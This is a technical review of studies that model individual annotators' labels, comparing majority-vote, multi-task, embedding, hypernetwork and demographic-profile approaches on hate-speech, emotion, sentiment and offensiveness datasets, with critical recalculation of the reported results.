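The model predicts a post's majority label by taking a vote of all 18 outputs, including those for the 15 or so annotators who never saw the post. The label it is scored against comes from only about three annotators. Suppose six of the 18 would call a post hateful. The full panel would vote "not hate", but three annotators drawn at random would produce a "hate" majority 25% of the time. In those cases, a model that predicted all 18 annotators perfectly would be marked wrong.

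### A gain of two points on majority labels

For the Gab posts, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation. They divided the posts into five parts, tested on each part in turn after training on the other four, and repeated the whole procedure five times with different shuffles. This is an item-held-out split. The table gives percentages, with standard deviations over the five repetitions:

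| Model | Precision, majority labels | Recall, majority labels | F1, majority labels | F1, individual labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-label | 49.53 | 68.78 | 57.32 ± 1.2 | not reported |
| Ensemble | 63.98 | 46.09 | 53.54 ± 1.0 | 60.94 ± 0.3 |
| Multi-label | 66.02 | 50.16 | 56.94 ± 1.0 | 60.65 ± 0.7 |
| Multi-task | 59.03 | 59.98 | 59.49 ± 0.2 | 63.20 ± 0.3 |

Precision is the share of a model's "hate" predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of hateful posts it finds. The F1 scores match the "hate" label alone, not an average over both labels.

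The multi-task model beat the majority-label model by 2.2 points. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues call this significant, but they name no test and give no p-value. The gap is nearly twice the larger standard deviation, so it probably isn't due only to chance in training. But all five repetitions reshuffled the same posts, so the standard deviations don't show how much the result would vary on new posts.

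Part of the gap may also come from how readily each model labels posts as hateful. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of posts a model flags relative to the number of hateful ones. The majority-label model flagged about 39% more posts than were hateful, the ensemble 28% fewer, and the multi-task model almost exactly the right number. Of the 1,945 posts on which the majority-label and multi-task models disagreed, 58% were harmless posts that only the majority-label model had flagged, often because they contained slurs or names of social groups. Raising that model's threshold for "hate" might have closed some of the gap, but the study doesn't report such a test.

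On GoEmotions, the comparison covered only the majority-label and multi-task models, and again only majority labels. These are the F1 scores:

| Emotion | Majority-label, 82 annotators | Multi-task, 82 annotators | Majority-label, 53 annotators | Multi-task, 53 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 40.38 | 39.01 | 41.95 | 42.75 |
| Disgust | 38.79 | 38.31 | 37.72 | 35.77 |
| Fear | 58.96 | 54.97 | 57.68 | 58.58 |
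| Joy | 47.80 | 49.53 | 47.45 | 46.26 |
| Sadness | 49.22 | 50.36 | 47.55 | 48.00 |
| Surprise | 40.96 | 38.97 | 39.44 | 40.22 |
| Average | 46.02 | 45.19 | 45.30 | 45.26 |

With all 82 annotators, the multi-task model did worse than the majority-vote model on four of the six emotions. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues attribute this to heads having too little training data. Twenty-nine annotators had fewer than 1,000 training labels, and on average only 1.6% of an annotator's labels were positive for fear and 4.0% for joy. Some heads had no positive examples, so they presumably always predict that the emotion is absent.

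They then kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels. The multi-task model now scored higher on four emotions, and they write that it does significantly better when each head has enough data. The results don't support this, because the averages are practically equal and the differences for single emotions are small next to standard deviations of 1.2 to 6.4 points. The GoEmotions results therefore support the claim of "the same" performance, while the evidence for "better" comes from the Gab posts.

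When the separate outputs were divided over a post's label, the real annotators tended to be divided too. The division among the outputs tracked annotator disagreement better than the usual measures of a model's confidence. But predicting disagreement didn't require modeling each annotator, since a network with a single output, trained directly to predict the amount of disagreement, reached a similar correlation of 0.47.

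### Why 63 and 57 cannot be compared

All three multi-annotator models scored higher on individual labels than the majority-label model did on majority labels. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues note this and add that predicting individual labels and predicting majority labels are different tasks and not directly comparable. The majority-label model has no score on individual labels, so the table can't show whether separate outputs predict individuals any better.

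A rough calculation shows how different the tasks are. According to figures in Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, 9.4% of the Gab posts have the majority label "hate", and the annotators were unanimous on 75.4%. Assume that every post has three labels, and let s be the number of posts per 100 that split two to one in favour of "hate". A model that somehow knew every majority label would predict "hate" 28.3 times per 300 labels and be right 28.3 − s times. The annotators themselves said "hate" 52.9 − 2s times. Its F1 on individual labels would be

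F1 = 2 × (28.3 − s) / (81.1 − 2s)

which is 0.70 if s is 0 and 0.60 if s has its maximum of 9.4. This model would score 100 on majority labels and only 60 to 70 on individual ones.

Against that range, 63.2 looks good for a model that reached only 59.5 on majority labels. By the same arithmetic, using the multi-task model's predicted majority label for every annotator would score at most about 56. The heads had probably learned something about individuals, even if only which annotators use the label "hate" more often.

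This estimate cannot replace a test in which every model uses the same encoder and predicts the same individual labels. Testing the majority-label model this way only requires copying its prediction for each post to everyone who labelled it. A text-only baseline requires one more training run, on all 86,529 labels.

### The same labels for every model

Sarumi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2024), in *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling*, ran this kind of test on seven datasets, including both of the original ones. They also used an item-held-out split, with 10% of the items for testing. Their text-only baseline was a sentence encoder called SBERT. In the "user token" model, they added a learned vector for the annotator to the input of the same encoder. They also rebuilt the multi-task model. The table shows macro-F1:

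| Dataset | Individual: text-only | Individual: user token | Individual: multi-task | Majority: text-only | Majority: user token | Majority: multi-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab posts | 68.5 | 76.5 | 70.5 | 67.5 | 69.7 | 66.7 |
| GoEmotions | 68.6 | 70.2 | 68.3 | 67.0 | 67.4 | 66.7 |
| Reddit verdicts | 53.3 | 58.5 | 53.5 | 51.6 | 58.7 | 49.5 |
| Offensive tweets | 73.0 | 77.7 | 75.7 | 79.8 | 80.6 | 76.4 |
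| Brexit tweets | 68.6 | 77.6 | 71.7 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 70.2 |
| Abuse of chatbots | 85.9 | 88.5 | 82.3 | 87.6 | 88.8 | 83.1 |
| Sexism in Arabic tweets | 61.7 | 62.1 | 56.6 | 65.3 | 62.1 | 55.3 |

Adding the user token improved predictions of individual labels over the text-only baseline on every dataset, by 4.5 points on average. The gain was 8 points on the Gab posts but only 0.4 on the Arabic tweets, and without standard deviations it is hard to tell whether the smallest gains are real. On majority labels, the average gain was about 1 point. Knowing the annotator therefore helps predict individual labels, at least when the model has already seen that annotator's labels on other items.

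The multi-task model did much worse. It scored about the same as the text-only baseline on individual labels and below it on majority labels on all seven datasets, including the Gab posts, where the original study had found its gain. But the comparison is confounded, because the multi-task model used BERT and the others used SBERT.

The rebuilt model may also have been a weak version of the original. Sarumi and colleagues write that it outperforms the results in the original paper, but they compare their macro-F1, which includes the much easier label "not hate", with scores that appear to cover only "hate". Converted to macro-F1, the original 63.2 would be about 78 or 79, well above their 70.5. Differences in the data split or in how they averaged over annotators might explain some of this gap. Their results are good evidence for user tokens over a text-only baseline, but weaker evidence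 against separate heads.

The model that best predicted individuals was often not the one that best predicted the majority. Sarumi and colleagues also tried models whose annotator vector starts from the average of the texts the person labelled positive and the average of those they labelled negative. With these models included, the best model for individual labels differed from the best for majority labels on three of the seven datasets and for five of the six emotions. On the Brexit tweets, the text-only baseline predicted the majority best but was 9 points behind the user token model for individuals. Researchers who report only majority-label results can therefore recommend the wrong model for predicting individuals.

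They also trained models on nearly 3,000 smaller samples of these datasets. The gain over the baseline correlated most strongly with the number of labels per annotator (0.47), and on most datasets it levelled off after a couple of hundred labels.

Belay and colleagues group annotators who tend to agree and train one output per group, as Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues had suggested for datasets with thousands of annotators. On the Gab posts, Belay and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 73.6 for three groups and 47.4 for a model trained on majority labels. Most of this 26-point gap probably arises because the majority-label model failed to learn. Always answering "not hate" would score 47.5, and Sarumi and colleagues' text-only baseline reached 67.5 on majority labels from the same corpus.

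### Learning who is strict

Mokhberian and colleagues reported the score for the majority-label model that the original study left out. As the previous section described, separate heads scored higher than that model on pooled F1 but lower on the annotator average, while annotator embeddings scored higher on both. On majority labels, these models all scored within about 1.5 points of each other, except for one variant of the embedding model that was unstable on irony.

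The separate heads helped with annotators who had unusual views. On the toxic tweets, the majority-label model's accuracy for the quarter of annotators who agreed least with the majority differed by 20 points from its accuracy for everyone else. The gap was 4 points with separate heads and 5 with embeddings. On irony, it only shrank from 14 points to 12. Mokhberian and colleagues had no text-only baseline, so some of their F1 gains may come from training on all the labels.

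Their embedding model, called AART, is simple enough to see what it can learn about a person. It adds the annotator's vector f(a) to the text's vector e(x) and passes the sum to an output layer shared by everyone. If that layer is a single linear one, as the description suggests, the score for a label is

w · (e(x) + f(a)) + b = w · e(x) + w · f(a) + b

The personal part, w · f(a), is the same for every text. AART can therefore learn that Dee calls things offensive more readily than Ana, but not that Dee objects to insults and Ana to swearing. Separate heads can learn both, but they need more labels. AART's better results suggest that much of what a model can learn about annotators in these datasets is how strict they are. In preference data, such a constant cancels out, as the first section explained.

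Mokhberian and colleagues also added invented annotators, eight who always gave the majority label and eight who always contradicted it. A constant shift can't reproduce the labels of someone who always contradicts the majority. A plot of the learned vectors clearly separated the two groups. But AART's training also pulls together the vectors of people who agree on a text and pushes apart those of people who disagree, which could produce this separation by itself.

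Ignatev and colleagues built a model that is less restricted. They use a hypernetwork, a small network that generates parameters for another network. From an annotator's identifier, it produces small corrections to the layers of a text encoder that otherwise stays fixed. Only 5.6 million parameters need training, compared with about 125 million for AART. The table gives its macro-F1, averaged over annotators and pooled, with the difference from the majority-label model in brackets, and the correlation between real and predicted disagreement:

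| Dataset | Annotator-level F1 | Pooled F1 | Disagreement correlation | AART's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 70.2 (+3.4) | 78.1 (+6.1) | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Irony | 53.2 (−5.4) | 65.1 (+4.9) | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Toxic tweets | 73.8 (+5.2) | 76.2 (+4.2) | 0.66 | 0.54 |

On irony, the hypernetwork gained 5 points on the pooled score and lost 5 on the annotator average. Prolific annotators can't be the main reason, because each irony annotator gave roughly 200 labels. Differences in how readily annotators call a text ironic could explain it. Suppose one person calls 80% of texts ironic and another 20%, and a model always answers "ironic" for the first and "not ironic" for the second. Its pooled macro-F1 is 0.80, but its macro-F1 for each person is only 0.44, because it gives that person the same answer for every text. The hypernetwork was also better than AART at predicting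 which texts people would disagree on, although its annotator-level F1 was 6.5 points lower.

On the Brexit tweets, the hypernetwork did worse than a majority-label model, with a pooled F1 of 58.3 (standard deviation 9.8) compared with 64.6. Ignatev and colleagues took the scores of all the comparison models from earlier papers without rerunning them, so differences of a point or two mean little. They also had no text-only baseline.

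*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) offers more direct evidence that annotators differ in strictness. It uses HateXplain, a dataset whose annotators also highlighted the words that led to their label. When two annotators disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, they had highlighted largely the same words in 73% of cases. They had apparently noticed the same thing but applied different thresholds for calling it hateful. Yet training on majority labels, on the distribution of labels or with one head per annotator didn't restore accuracy on these borderline posts. Only the calibration of the probabilities improved.

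## Annotator embeddings tested on known and on new annotators: Deng and colleagues, 2023

If annotators differ mainly in how strict they are, a model needs little information about each person beyond how often they use each label. In 2023, Deng and colleagues tested an annotator representation containing only this information, alongside an ordinary annotator embedding. Both improved accuracy for people whose other labels were in the training data, and together they raised it by up to 17.5 percentage points. For new annotators, neither improved accuracy, and on one dataset both clearly lowered it.

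### The TID-8 collection

The experiments use TID-8, a collection of eight existing datasets that record who gave each label. To limit careless labels, Deng and colleagues relied on datasets whose creators had controlled quality in some way. Five of the eight have more than 50 annotators:

| Dataset | What annotators judge | Possible labels | Annotators | Labels per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
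| Sentiment | How positive or negative a text is | 5 | 1,481 | 41 |
| GoEmotions | Whether a comment's emotion is positive, negative, ambiguous or neutral | 4 | 82 | 2,361 |
| Humour | Which of two texts is funnier, or a tie | 3 | 1,059 | 133 |
| CommitmentBank | How far a passage implies or contradicts a statement | 7 | 496 | 24 |
| MultiDomain Agreement | Whether a tweet is offensive | 2 | 819 | 60 |

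MultiDomain Agreement is the set of offensive tweets from the earlier sections. The other three datasets have only three to six annotators each.

The sentiment data come from a 2018 project by Mark Díaz and colleagues on age bias in sentiment analysis. The annotators' age groups start at 50. Díaz and colleagues discarded responses that took less than half the median time, but the remaining annotators still disagreed a lot. For example, four of them read a text that praised the food in a Californian hotel bar. Two called it very positive, one neutral and one somewhat negative.

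### Two ways to represent a person

The annotator embedding has 768 numbers per person. Deng and colleagues call their other representation an "annotation embedding", but "label average" describes it better. The model learns one vector v(l) for each possible label l, and it represents a person by the average of the vectors for the labels they gave to other training examples. If p_a(l) is the share of those labels that are l, then

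label average of a = Σ p_a(l) × v(l)

Two people who each call half of the texts offensive thus get practically the same label average, even if they disagree about every text. When there are only two labels, all the averages lie on a straight line between two vectors. Deng and colleagues noticed such a spectrum when they plotted the annotators of the offensive tweets, and suggested that it might reflect political beliefs. It may, but the formula would produce a line whatever people's reasons for their labels were.

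BERT receives a text as a sequence of vectors, with an extra one at the front that it later uses for classification. Deng and colleagues add the person's vector E(a), of either kind, to this front vector after multiplying it by a weight:

new front vector = front vector + α × E(a), where α = (W_s s) · (W_a E(a))

Here s is the average of the text's input vectors, and W_s and W_a are learned matrices. The weight α is a single number that depends on both the text and the person, so a person's vector can matter more for some texts than for others. With the annotator embedding, the model can therefore in principle learn how a person reacts to content, which AART apparently can't do.

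### The gain on known annotators and its loss on new ones

In the test on known annotators, the same people supplied the training and test labels. In the test on new annotators, Deng and colleagues trained on 70% of the annotators and tested on the remaining 30%. The table gives pooled accuracy in percent for BERT-base, averaged over ten runs. "Best" is the highest score among the annotator embedding, the label average and the two combined.

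| Dataset | Known: text-only | Known: best | Gain | New: text-only | New: best | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 47.09 | 64.61 | +17.52 | 43.93 | 40.82 | −3.11 |
| GoEmotions | 63.04 | 69.98 | +6.94 | 62.86 | 61.98 | −0.88 |
| Humour | 54.26 | 58.15 | +3.89 | 54.33 | 53.53 | −0.80 |
| CommitmentBank | 40.83 | 44.41 | +3.58 | 40.78 | 40.80 | +0.02 |
| MultiDomain Agreement | 75.06 | 76.70 | +1.64 | 74.91 | 74.24 | −0.67 |

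Deng and colleagues describe the loss on new annotators as "minimal to none" on every dataset except sentiment. This is correct if loss means the drop below the text-only baseline, which is less than one point on those four datasets. But none of the gain from knowing the annotator carries over to new annotators, so a developer who read only that the loss was minimal might wrongly expect to keep most of the seven-point gain on GoEmotions for new users.

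This result was to be expected because an annotator embedding holds no information about people absent from training (see the first section). The new annotators also had no training labels to average, so the formula for the label average gives 0/0, and Deng and colleagues don't say what they used instead. The small losses arose because the model was trained to use information that was missing for new annotators. Deng and colleagues say that new annotators were not their main focus, and they ran this test only with BERT-base.

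The scores in the "best" columns are also somewhat inflated, because they show whichever method scored highest on each test, and that method changes between the two tests. On sentiment, the combination scored highest for known annotators but reached only 37.90% for new ones, six points below text-only. On the offensive tweets, the label average scored highest for known annotators but fell 1.4 points short for new ones.

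On the new sentiment annotators, all three variants were also less accurate than always choosing the label most common among all annotators, which was right 42.56% of the time. Their macro-F1 was higher than that baseline's, at 24 to 29 compared with 12. But the text-only model reached 31, so the embeddings lowered this score as well.

The drop from 64.61% to 40.82% on sentiment exaggerates the difference between known and new annotators, because the two tests use different labels. The test on known annotators has 1,419 labels and the test on new annotators has 18,215, according to the data card for *TID-8*. The mix of labels also differs, since the constant answer was right 37.49% of the time for known annotators and 42.56% for new ones. Comparing each model with the text-only baseline on the same test is safer.

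### Whether the test texts were also in the training data

Deng and colleagues test on known annotators with what they call an "annotation split", which is a mixture of item-held-out and label-level splits. They kept a dataset's original split if it had one. Otherwise, they divided each annotator's labels separately, putting about 70% in the training set, so labels for the same text can appear in both the training and test sets.

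The last column of this table is inferred from that rule and from the label counts on the data card, not from a comparison of the texts themselves:

| Dataset | Split | Labels per text | Test texts also in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiDomain Agreement | Original | 5 | Probably not |
| Brexit tweets | Original | 6 | Probably not |
| *Friends* dialogue | Original | 3 | Probably not |
| Sentiment | Original | 4.3 | Unclear |
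| GoEmotions | By annotator | 3.4 | For over 90% of test labels |
| Humour | By annotator | 5 | For about 99% |
| CommitmentBank | By annotator | 9.6 | For practically all |
| Pejorative words | By annotator | 2 | For about 70% |

In the first three datasets, the number of training labels is a multiple of the number of labels per text, as one would expect if the split kept each text's labels together. The offensive tweets, for example, have 32,960 training labels, which is five for each of 6,592 tweets. For the datasets split by annotator, the percentages are calculated as in the first section, assuming a random division. The GoEmotions training set has 39 fewer labels than an exact 70%, about as many as would be lost by rounding down for each of 82 annotators.

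The *Friends* data show how much a model can gain from having already seen the texts it is tested on. Annotators judged whether a line from the television series answers a yes-or-no question. They almost never disagreed, so one person's label usually predicts the others'. The text-only baseline scored 61.76% on the original split but 84.55% on new annotators, whose items it had very probably seen with other people's labels.

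But the leak isn't always that large. On the offensive tweets, the text-only model scored 75.06% in the first test and 74.91% in the second, although most of the tweets in the second were presumably also in the training data. BERT-base trained for only three epochs and apparently memorised little when a text's labels conflicted. The leak may therefore have been small on GoEmotions, humour and CommitmentBank too.

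The text-only baseline had access to the same labels from other people as the embedding models, so shared texts don't make the comparison unfair, but they do affect what it measures. On GoEmotions, humour and CommitmentBank, the gains are mostly in predicting known annotators' missing labels on texts that others had labelled. Among the five larger datasets, only the offensive tweets clearly test known annotators on new texts, and the gain there is the smallest, at 1.6 points. Sarumi and colleagues later found that a similar annotator vector also improved predictions on held-out items, so shared texts aren't necessary for a benefit.

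### General leaning or response to content

A person's labels can differ from other people's for two reasons. Some people lean towards certain labels whatever the text is about, for instance because they avoid extreme answers. Others react differently to particular content, such as jokes about old age. One can write the model's score for label y, on text x and for annotator a, as a sum of three parts:

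score(x, y, a) = s(x, y) + b_a(y) + c_a(x, y)

The first part of a label's score is the same for everyone. The second is the person's general leaning, which doesn't depend on the text, and the third, c, is the person's response to the content. The model picks the label with the highest score. For a product that should adapt to someone's tastes, c is usually the interesting part.

Annotators' general leanings clearly matter for the sentiment data. Always predicting each annotator's most frequent training label, without using the text, is right 49.47% of the time, compared with 47.09% for the text-only baseline. Deng and colleagues found the same pattern on a toxicity dataset they tested separately, where the annotator's usual label scored 55.39%, the text-only baseline 53.17%, and the annotator embeddings 58.63%.

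The best model on the sentiment data is still 15 points better than guessing each person's most frequent label, but a model can beat that baseline even if people don't differ in how they respond to content. Suppose half the texts are positive and half negative, and Ana always answers "somewhat" and Ben always "very". A text-only model can predict the direction but not the strength, so it is right half the time, as is guessing each person's most frequent label. A model that combines the text with each person's leaning is always right, even though c is zero and both people react to every text in the same way.

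Deng and colleagues found signs of such habits. Annotators who often chose "somewhat negative" also tended to choose "somewhat positive" often. The two "very" labels were linked in the same way, but more weakly.

The label average gives a better estimate of how much general leaning can explain, because it contains nothing except how often a person used each label. These are the accuracies for known annotators with BERT-base:

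| Dataset | Own most frequent label | Text-only | Label average | Best embedding | Share of the best gain reached by the label average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 49.47 | 47.09 | 62.88 | 64.61 | 90% |
| GoEmotions | 41.27 | 63.04 | 68.49 | 69.98 | 79% |
| Humour | 45.65 | 54.26 | 56.72 | 58.15 | 63% |
| CommitmentBank | 25.58 | 40.83 | 44.00 | 44.41 | 89% |
| MultiDomain Agreement | 61.71 | 75.06 | 76.70 | 76.70 | 100% |

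On sentiment, the label average alone accounts for 15.8 points of the 17.5-point gain. The remaining 1.7 points are weak evidence of any other effect, since the test has only 1,419 labels. Deng and colleagues also ran this test with five other encoders. Adding the annotator embedding to the label average raised accuracy with three of the six encoders and lowered it with the other three, and the average change was a gain of 0.3 points. Most of the sentiment gain therefore probably comes from annotators' general leanings. Annotators may well also differ in how they respond to content, but 41 labels per person is little data for learning those differences.

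On GoEmotions, by contrast, the annotator embedding beat the label average with all six encoders, by 1.1 to 1.8 points. On the humour dataset, it beat the average with five of the six. Annotators gave more labels each in these two datasets than in the other three, over 2,000 on average for GoEmotions, so the model had more data for learning individual reactions. Deng and colleagues suggest that annotator embeddings capture individual differences in emotion and humour, which fits these results. However, the embedding might also just be a more accurate representation of the general leaning that the label average captures.

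The humour data are the most similar to the preference pairs used for reward models, and the label average still gained 2.5 points on them. An annotator's strictness cancels out when they compare two items, but these annotators could also call a tie, and some people presumably do so more often than others. A personalised reward model tested on data with ties could therefore gain accuracy by learning how often each person calls a tie, without learning anything about which answers they like.

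The label average doesn't separate b from c perfectly. Forty-one labels can be spread over five categories in 148,995 ways, so many of the 1,481 sentiment annotators probably have a label average that nobody else has. In principle, a network could recognise individuals by it, although three passes over the data leave little opportunity to memorise them. People who use labels similarly may also share tastes in content. For either reason, some of the label average's effect could come from differences in how annotators respond to content.

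Two further experiments seem relevant but don't settle the question. In the first, Deng and colleagues trained BERT-base with the text and both representations, then removed either the text or the representations at test time. The model did best with all the inputs. But its score may drop when an input is missing simply because it was never trained that way. Training a separate model for each set of inputs would be a fairer test, and always predicting each annotator's most frequent label already shows how well one can do without the text.

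In the second experiment, Deng and colleagues removed the weight α. On sentiment, the annotator embedding's score fell from 60.23% to 46.08%, slightly below text-only, and the label average's score fell from 62.88% to 57.57%. These drops might suggest that people's responses to content matter, since α depends on the text. A simpler explanation is that α also changes how strongly the person's vector affects the model. The learning rate was low and each person had few labels, so the unweighted vectors may have changed too little during training to be useful.

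Deng and colleagues also sorted the sentiment annotators into five clusters by their label averages and found different typical demographics in each. They gave rare demographic groups more weight to correct for group size, so a group with only two members would look highly typical of a cluster if both happened to land in it. Without a comparison with randomly formed clusters, it is hard to tell whether demographics were related to how people used the labels.

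If general leaning explains most of the sentiment gain, a few labels from each new annotator might restore a good part of it. One can compute a newcomer's label average from the label vectors the model has already learned, without further training. The estimate would be rough at first. For a label that someone uses a quarter of the time, the standard error of the estimated share is about 14 percentage points after ten labels and 7 after forty. Deng and colleagues did not report such a few-shot test, so their results don't show how many labels a newcomer would have to give.

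## Identifiers and demographic profiles in fine-tuned language models: Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025

Asking new annotators for their age, gender, race and education is much less work than asking each of them for a few dozen labels. If people with similar backgrounds label alike, a model could learn the pattern from its training annotators and apply it to anyone whose demographic profile is known. Orlikowski and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a language model on five tasks. Profiles improved its predictions for annotators seen in training but made almost no difference for new ones. The gain seems to come mainly from profiles so specific that they single out one person.

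### Five tasks and four inputs

The DeMo dataset combines five existing datasets and contains 21,632 texts, 2,614 annotators and 147,648 labels. All the annotators were from the United States. Orlikowski and colleagues chose tasks on which earlier research had reported demographic effects, so demographic profiles had a fair chance to improve predictions.

| Task | What annotators rate | Items | Annotators | Labels | Training labels per known annotator | New annotators in the test |
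|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy | Tweets | 1,993 | 261 | 12,516 | 34 | 53 |
| Offensiveness | Reddit comments | 1,500 | 262 | 13,036 | 35 | 53 |
| Politeness | Emails | 3,718 | 506 | 25,042 | 35 | 102 |
| Safety | Conversations with a chatbot | 350 | 104 | 36,400 | 244 | 25 |
| Sentiment | Tweets | 14,071 | 1,481 | 60,654 | 29 | 297 |

The safety task has three labels ("yes", "unsure" and "no"), and the other tasks use a scale from 1 to 5. The 104 safety annotators are those who passed a quality filter, but the training and test sets contain 123 people, so the experiments apparently include 19 whom the filter would remove. This may exaggerate the value of identifiers on the safety task, because someone who always gives the same answer is easy to predict from their identifier.

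Orlikowski and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open model from 2024 that is small by current standards. They added an output layer that scores each possible rating and trained with LoRA, which adjusts small added matrices instead of all the weights. They compared four inputs: the text alone, with a profile, with an identifier, and with both. A profile is a short line such as "hispanic/latino, 40 to 44 years old, a woman, a college degree", and an identifier is just a number.

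Orlikowski and colleagues tested each input on two splits, one that held out items and one that held out annotators. In the annotator split, nearly all the test texts were also in the training data, even for sentiment, where the training set contained 13,991 of the 14,071 tweets.

Orlikowski and colleagues ran training 30 times for each combination of task, input and split, using different random seeds, and averaged the macro-F1 scores. This many runs can reveal small differences between inputs, but the confidence intervals reflect only random variation in training, because the test annotators were apparently the same in every run. On the safety task, the result for new annotators comes from 25 people, and a different 25 might give a somewhat different result.

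### Known annotators and new ones

The scores appear only in charts, on an axis that runs from 0.20 to 0.50. For known annotators, adding profiles to the text raised macro-F1 a little on all five tasks, and adding identifiers raised it much more. A model given both did about as well as one given identifiers alone. Another model, Mistral 7B, showed the same pattern in a smaller check on intimacy and offensiveness.

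For new annotators, all four inputs scored almost the same on every task. This was to be expected for the identifiers. The profiles could have helped, because the training data contained many people of the same age, gender, race or education, but they barely improved on the text-only baseline.

The offensiveness task shows how macro-F1 affects these comparisons. Most of its labels are at the low end of the scale, and the text-only model learned to predict the most common rating almost every time. With five ratings, a model that always gives the same answer can't score above 0.20. The fine-tuned text-only model scored slightly below the same language model with no training on the labels. An identifier can raise macro-F1 considerably here just by letting the model learn which people use the higher ratings.

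The gain from identifiers may thus come largely from learning annotators' general leanings, as in the experiments of Deng and colleagues, who used the same sentiment data. Orlikowski and colleagues didn't include a baseline that predicts each annotator's most frequent label, so their results don't show how much the model learned about people's reactions to particular content.

Orlikowski and colleagues also asked Llama 3, without fine-tuning, to play a person with a given profile. On most tasks, the profile made no difference to the 8B model's score or slightly lowered it, but it raised the score by about 3 points on politeness. For a version about nine times larger, the profile slightly raised scores on intimacy, politeness and sentiment and lowered them on safety and offensiveness.

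### Profiles that point to one person

If the model had learned how age or education affects ratings, that knowledge should have carried over to new people. Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that it had instead used profiles as identifiers. In the offensiveness data, for example, there is only one Black man in his sixties with a college degree. The model can learn how he rates comments from his training labels, then use his profile to identify him.

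To test the suspicion, they compared the gain from profiles for two groups of known annotators. In one group, each person's combination of the four attributes was unique in the test data. The other group had the most common combinations (the top one for sentiment, the top three for safety and the top five for the other tasks). Profiles clearly improved predictions for people with unique combinations but brought no consistent or substantial gain for those with common ones.

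A short calculation shows why this pattern is to be expected even if demographics have no effect at all. Suppose that each annotator has a general leaning and that these leanings are independent of the profile and have variance σ². If k annotators share a profile, a model that sees only the profile can at best learn their average leaning. That average has variance σ²/k, so

share of the variation between known annotators that the profile explains = 1/k

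A unique profile therefore explains everything, a profile shared by two people explains half, and one shared by five explains a fifth. The most common sentiment profile, white women in their fifties with some college education, has 86 members and would explain about 1%. For a new person with the same profile, the share is zero regardless of group size, because the average comes from other people's labels.

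Averaged over all known annotators, the share is roughly the number of different profiles divided by the number of annotators. If 260 people had 130 different profiles, the profiles would account for about half the variation in leanings by chance alone. Adding attributes makes this worse because each one splits the groups further.

Partial identification probably matters especially on the sentiment task. Fewer than 86 of its 1,481 annotators have a unique profile, so they can't account for much of the overall gain. Profiles shared by a few people could explain the rest. Real demographic patterns are a less likely explanation, because profiles didn't help with the 297 new sentiment annotators.

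Orlikowski and colleagues note that the result may instead arise because people with rare profiles have had experiences that affect their judgements more strongly, in which case demographics would really matter more for them. An annotator-held-out split can't test this for someone with a unique profile, because that person is in either the training data or the test data. Orlikowski and colleagues still consider the identifier explanation more likely, since real identifiers helped so much.

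A more direct test would be to shuffle the profiles randomly among annotators, giving each person one false profile for all of training and testing. If profiles work only as identifiers, the false ones should help just as much with known annotators. If the researchers instead drew a new profile for every label, it would no longer identify anybody, and a drop in the score would fit either explanation.

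### Predicted spreads on divisive texts

Orlikowski and colleagues also examined whether the models predict the distribution of ratings on each text. They split each task's test texts at the median entropy of the real labels, into a half on which annotators mostly agreed and a half on which they were more divided. For each text, they then measured the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and real distributions.

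Profiles reduced the distance on the more divided texts, and identifiers reduced it further. The choice of input mattered much less on texts with more agreement. With identifiers, the distances for the two halves were nearly equal on every task except offensiveness.

Part of this improvement probably comes from how the spread was calculated. The description suggests that it is a count of the ratings the model predicts for a text's annotators. A text-only model then always puts 100% on one rating, like the majority predictor in the four-annotator example. If half the annotators give an email a 2 and the other half a 4, putting 100% on any rating from 2 to 4 gives a distance of 1 from the real spread. But the same model might have given each of the two ratings a probability of 50%, and using those probabilities would give a distance of 0. The comparison would therefore have been fairer if it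 had used the text-only model's probabilities.

### Studies with different answers

Two years earlier, in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) had run the same kind of test with false profiles on a different model. The title refers to the mistake of inferring an individual's behaviour from a group average. For example, white annotators may on average be more likely to call African-American English toxic, but that doesn't mean every white annotator is.

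The data were 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 annotators on 22,360 online comments. The baseline was the multi-task model of Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, which has a separate head for each annotator. In a second model, Orlikowski and colleagues added a layer shared by all annotators of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation, using one attribute at a time. In a third, they kept these layers but assigned annotators to groups at random, in the original proportions. They tested the models on new comments labelled by annotators who had appeared in the training data.

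Neither the real nor the random groups made a significant difference. For women's labels, macro-F1 was 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random ones. For men's labels, it was 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6 respectively. The scores for the 23 non-binary annotators varied too much between runs to support a conclusion, with standard deviations of 6 to 7.5 points.

These annotators had only about 17 training labels each, so information from similar people might have been useful, but the design may have made it hard to use. Each person's head starts from its own random values and processes the group layer's output in its own way, so the layer can't easily give all members of a group a common starting point. The result is good evidence that this kind of layer doesn't help, but weaker evidence about whether demographics help in general.

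*Jury Learning* (2022), by Mitchell Gordon, Michelle Lam and colleagues, seems to contradict this, but both results can be right because the two studies made different comparisons. *Jury Learning* uses the same toxicity data and a model derived from recommender systems to predict how individual people would rate a comment. A user can then choose the composition of a "jury" and see its combined verdict. According to Orlikowski and colleagues, demographic information improved the predictions in that study, but only relative to a model that predicts aggregated labels. The full model, which had both identifiers and demographics, did much better than one with demographics alone. *Jury Learning* didn't test identifiers without demographics, so it doesn't show whether demographics add anything when the model already has the annotator's identifier.

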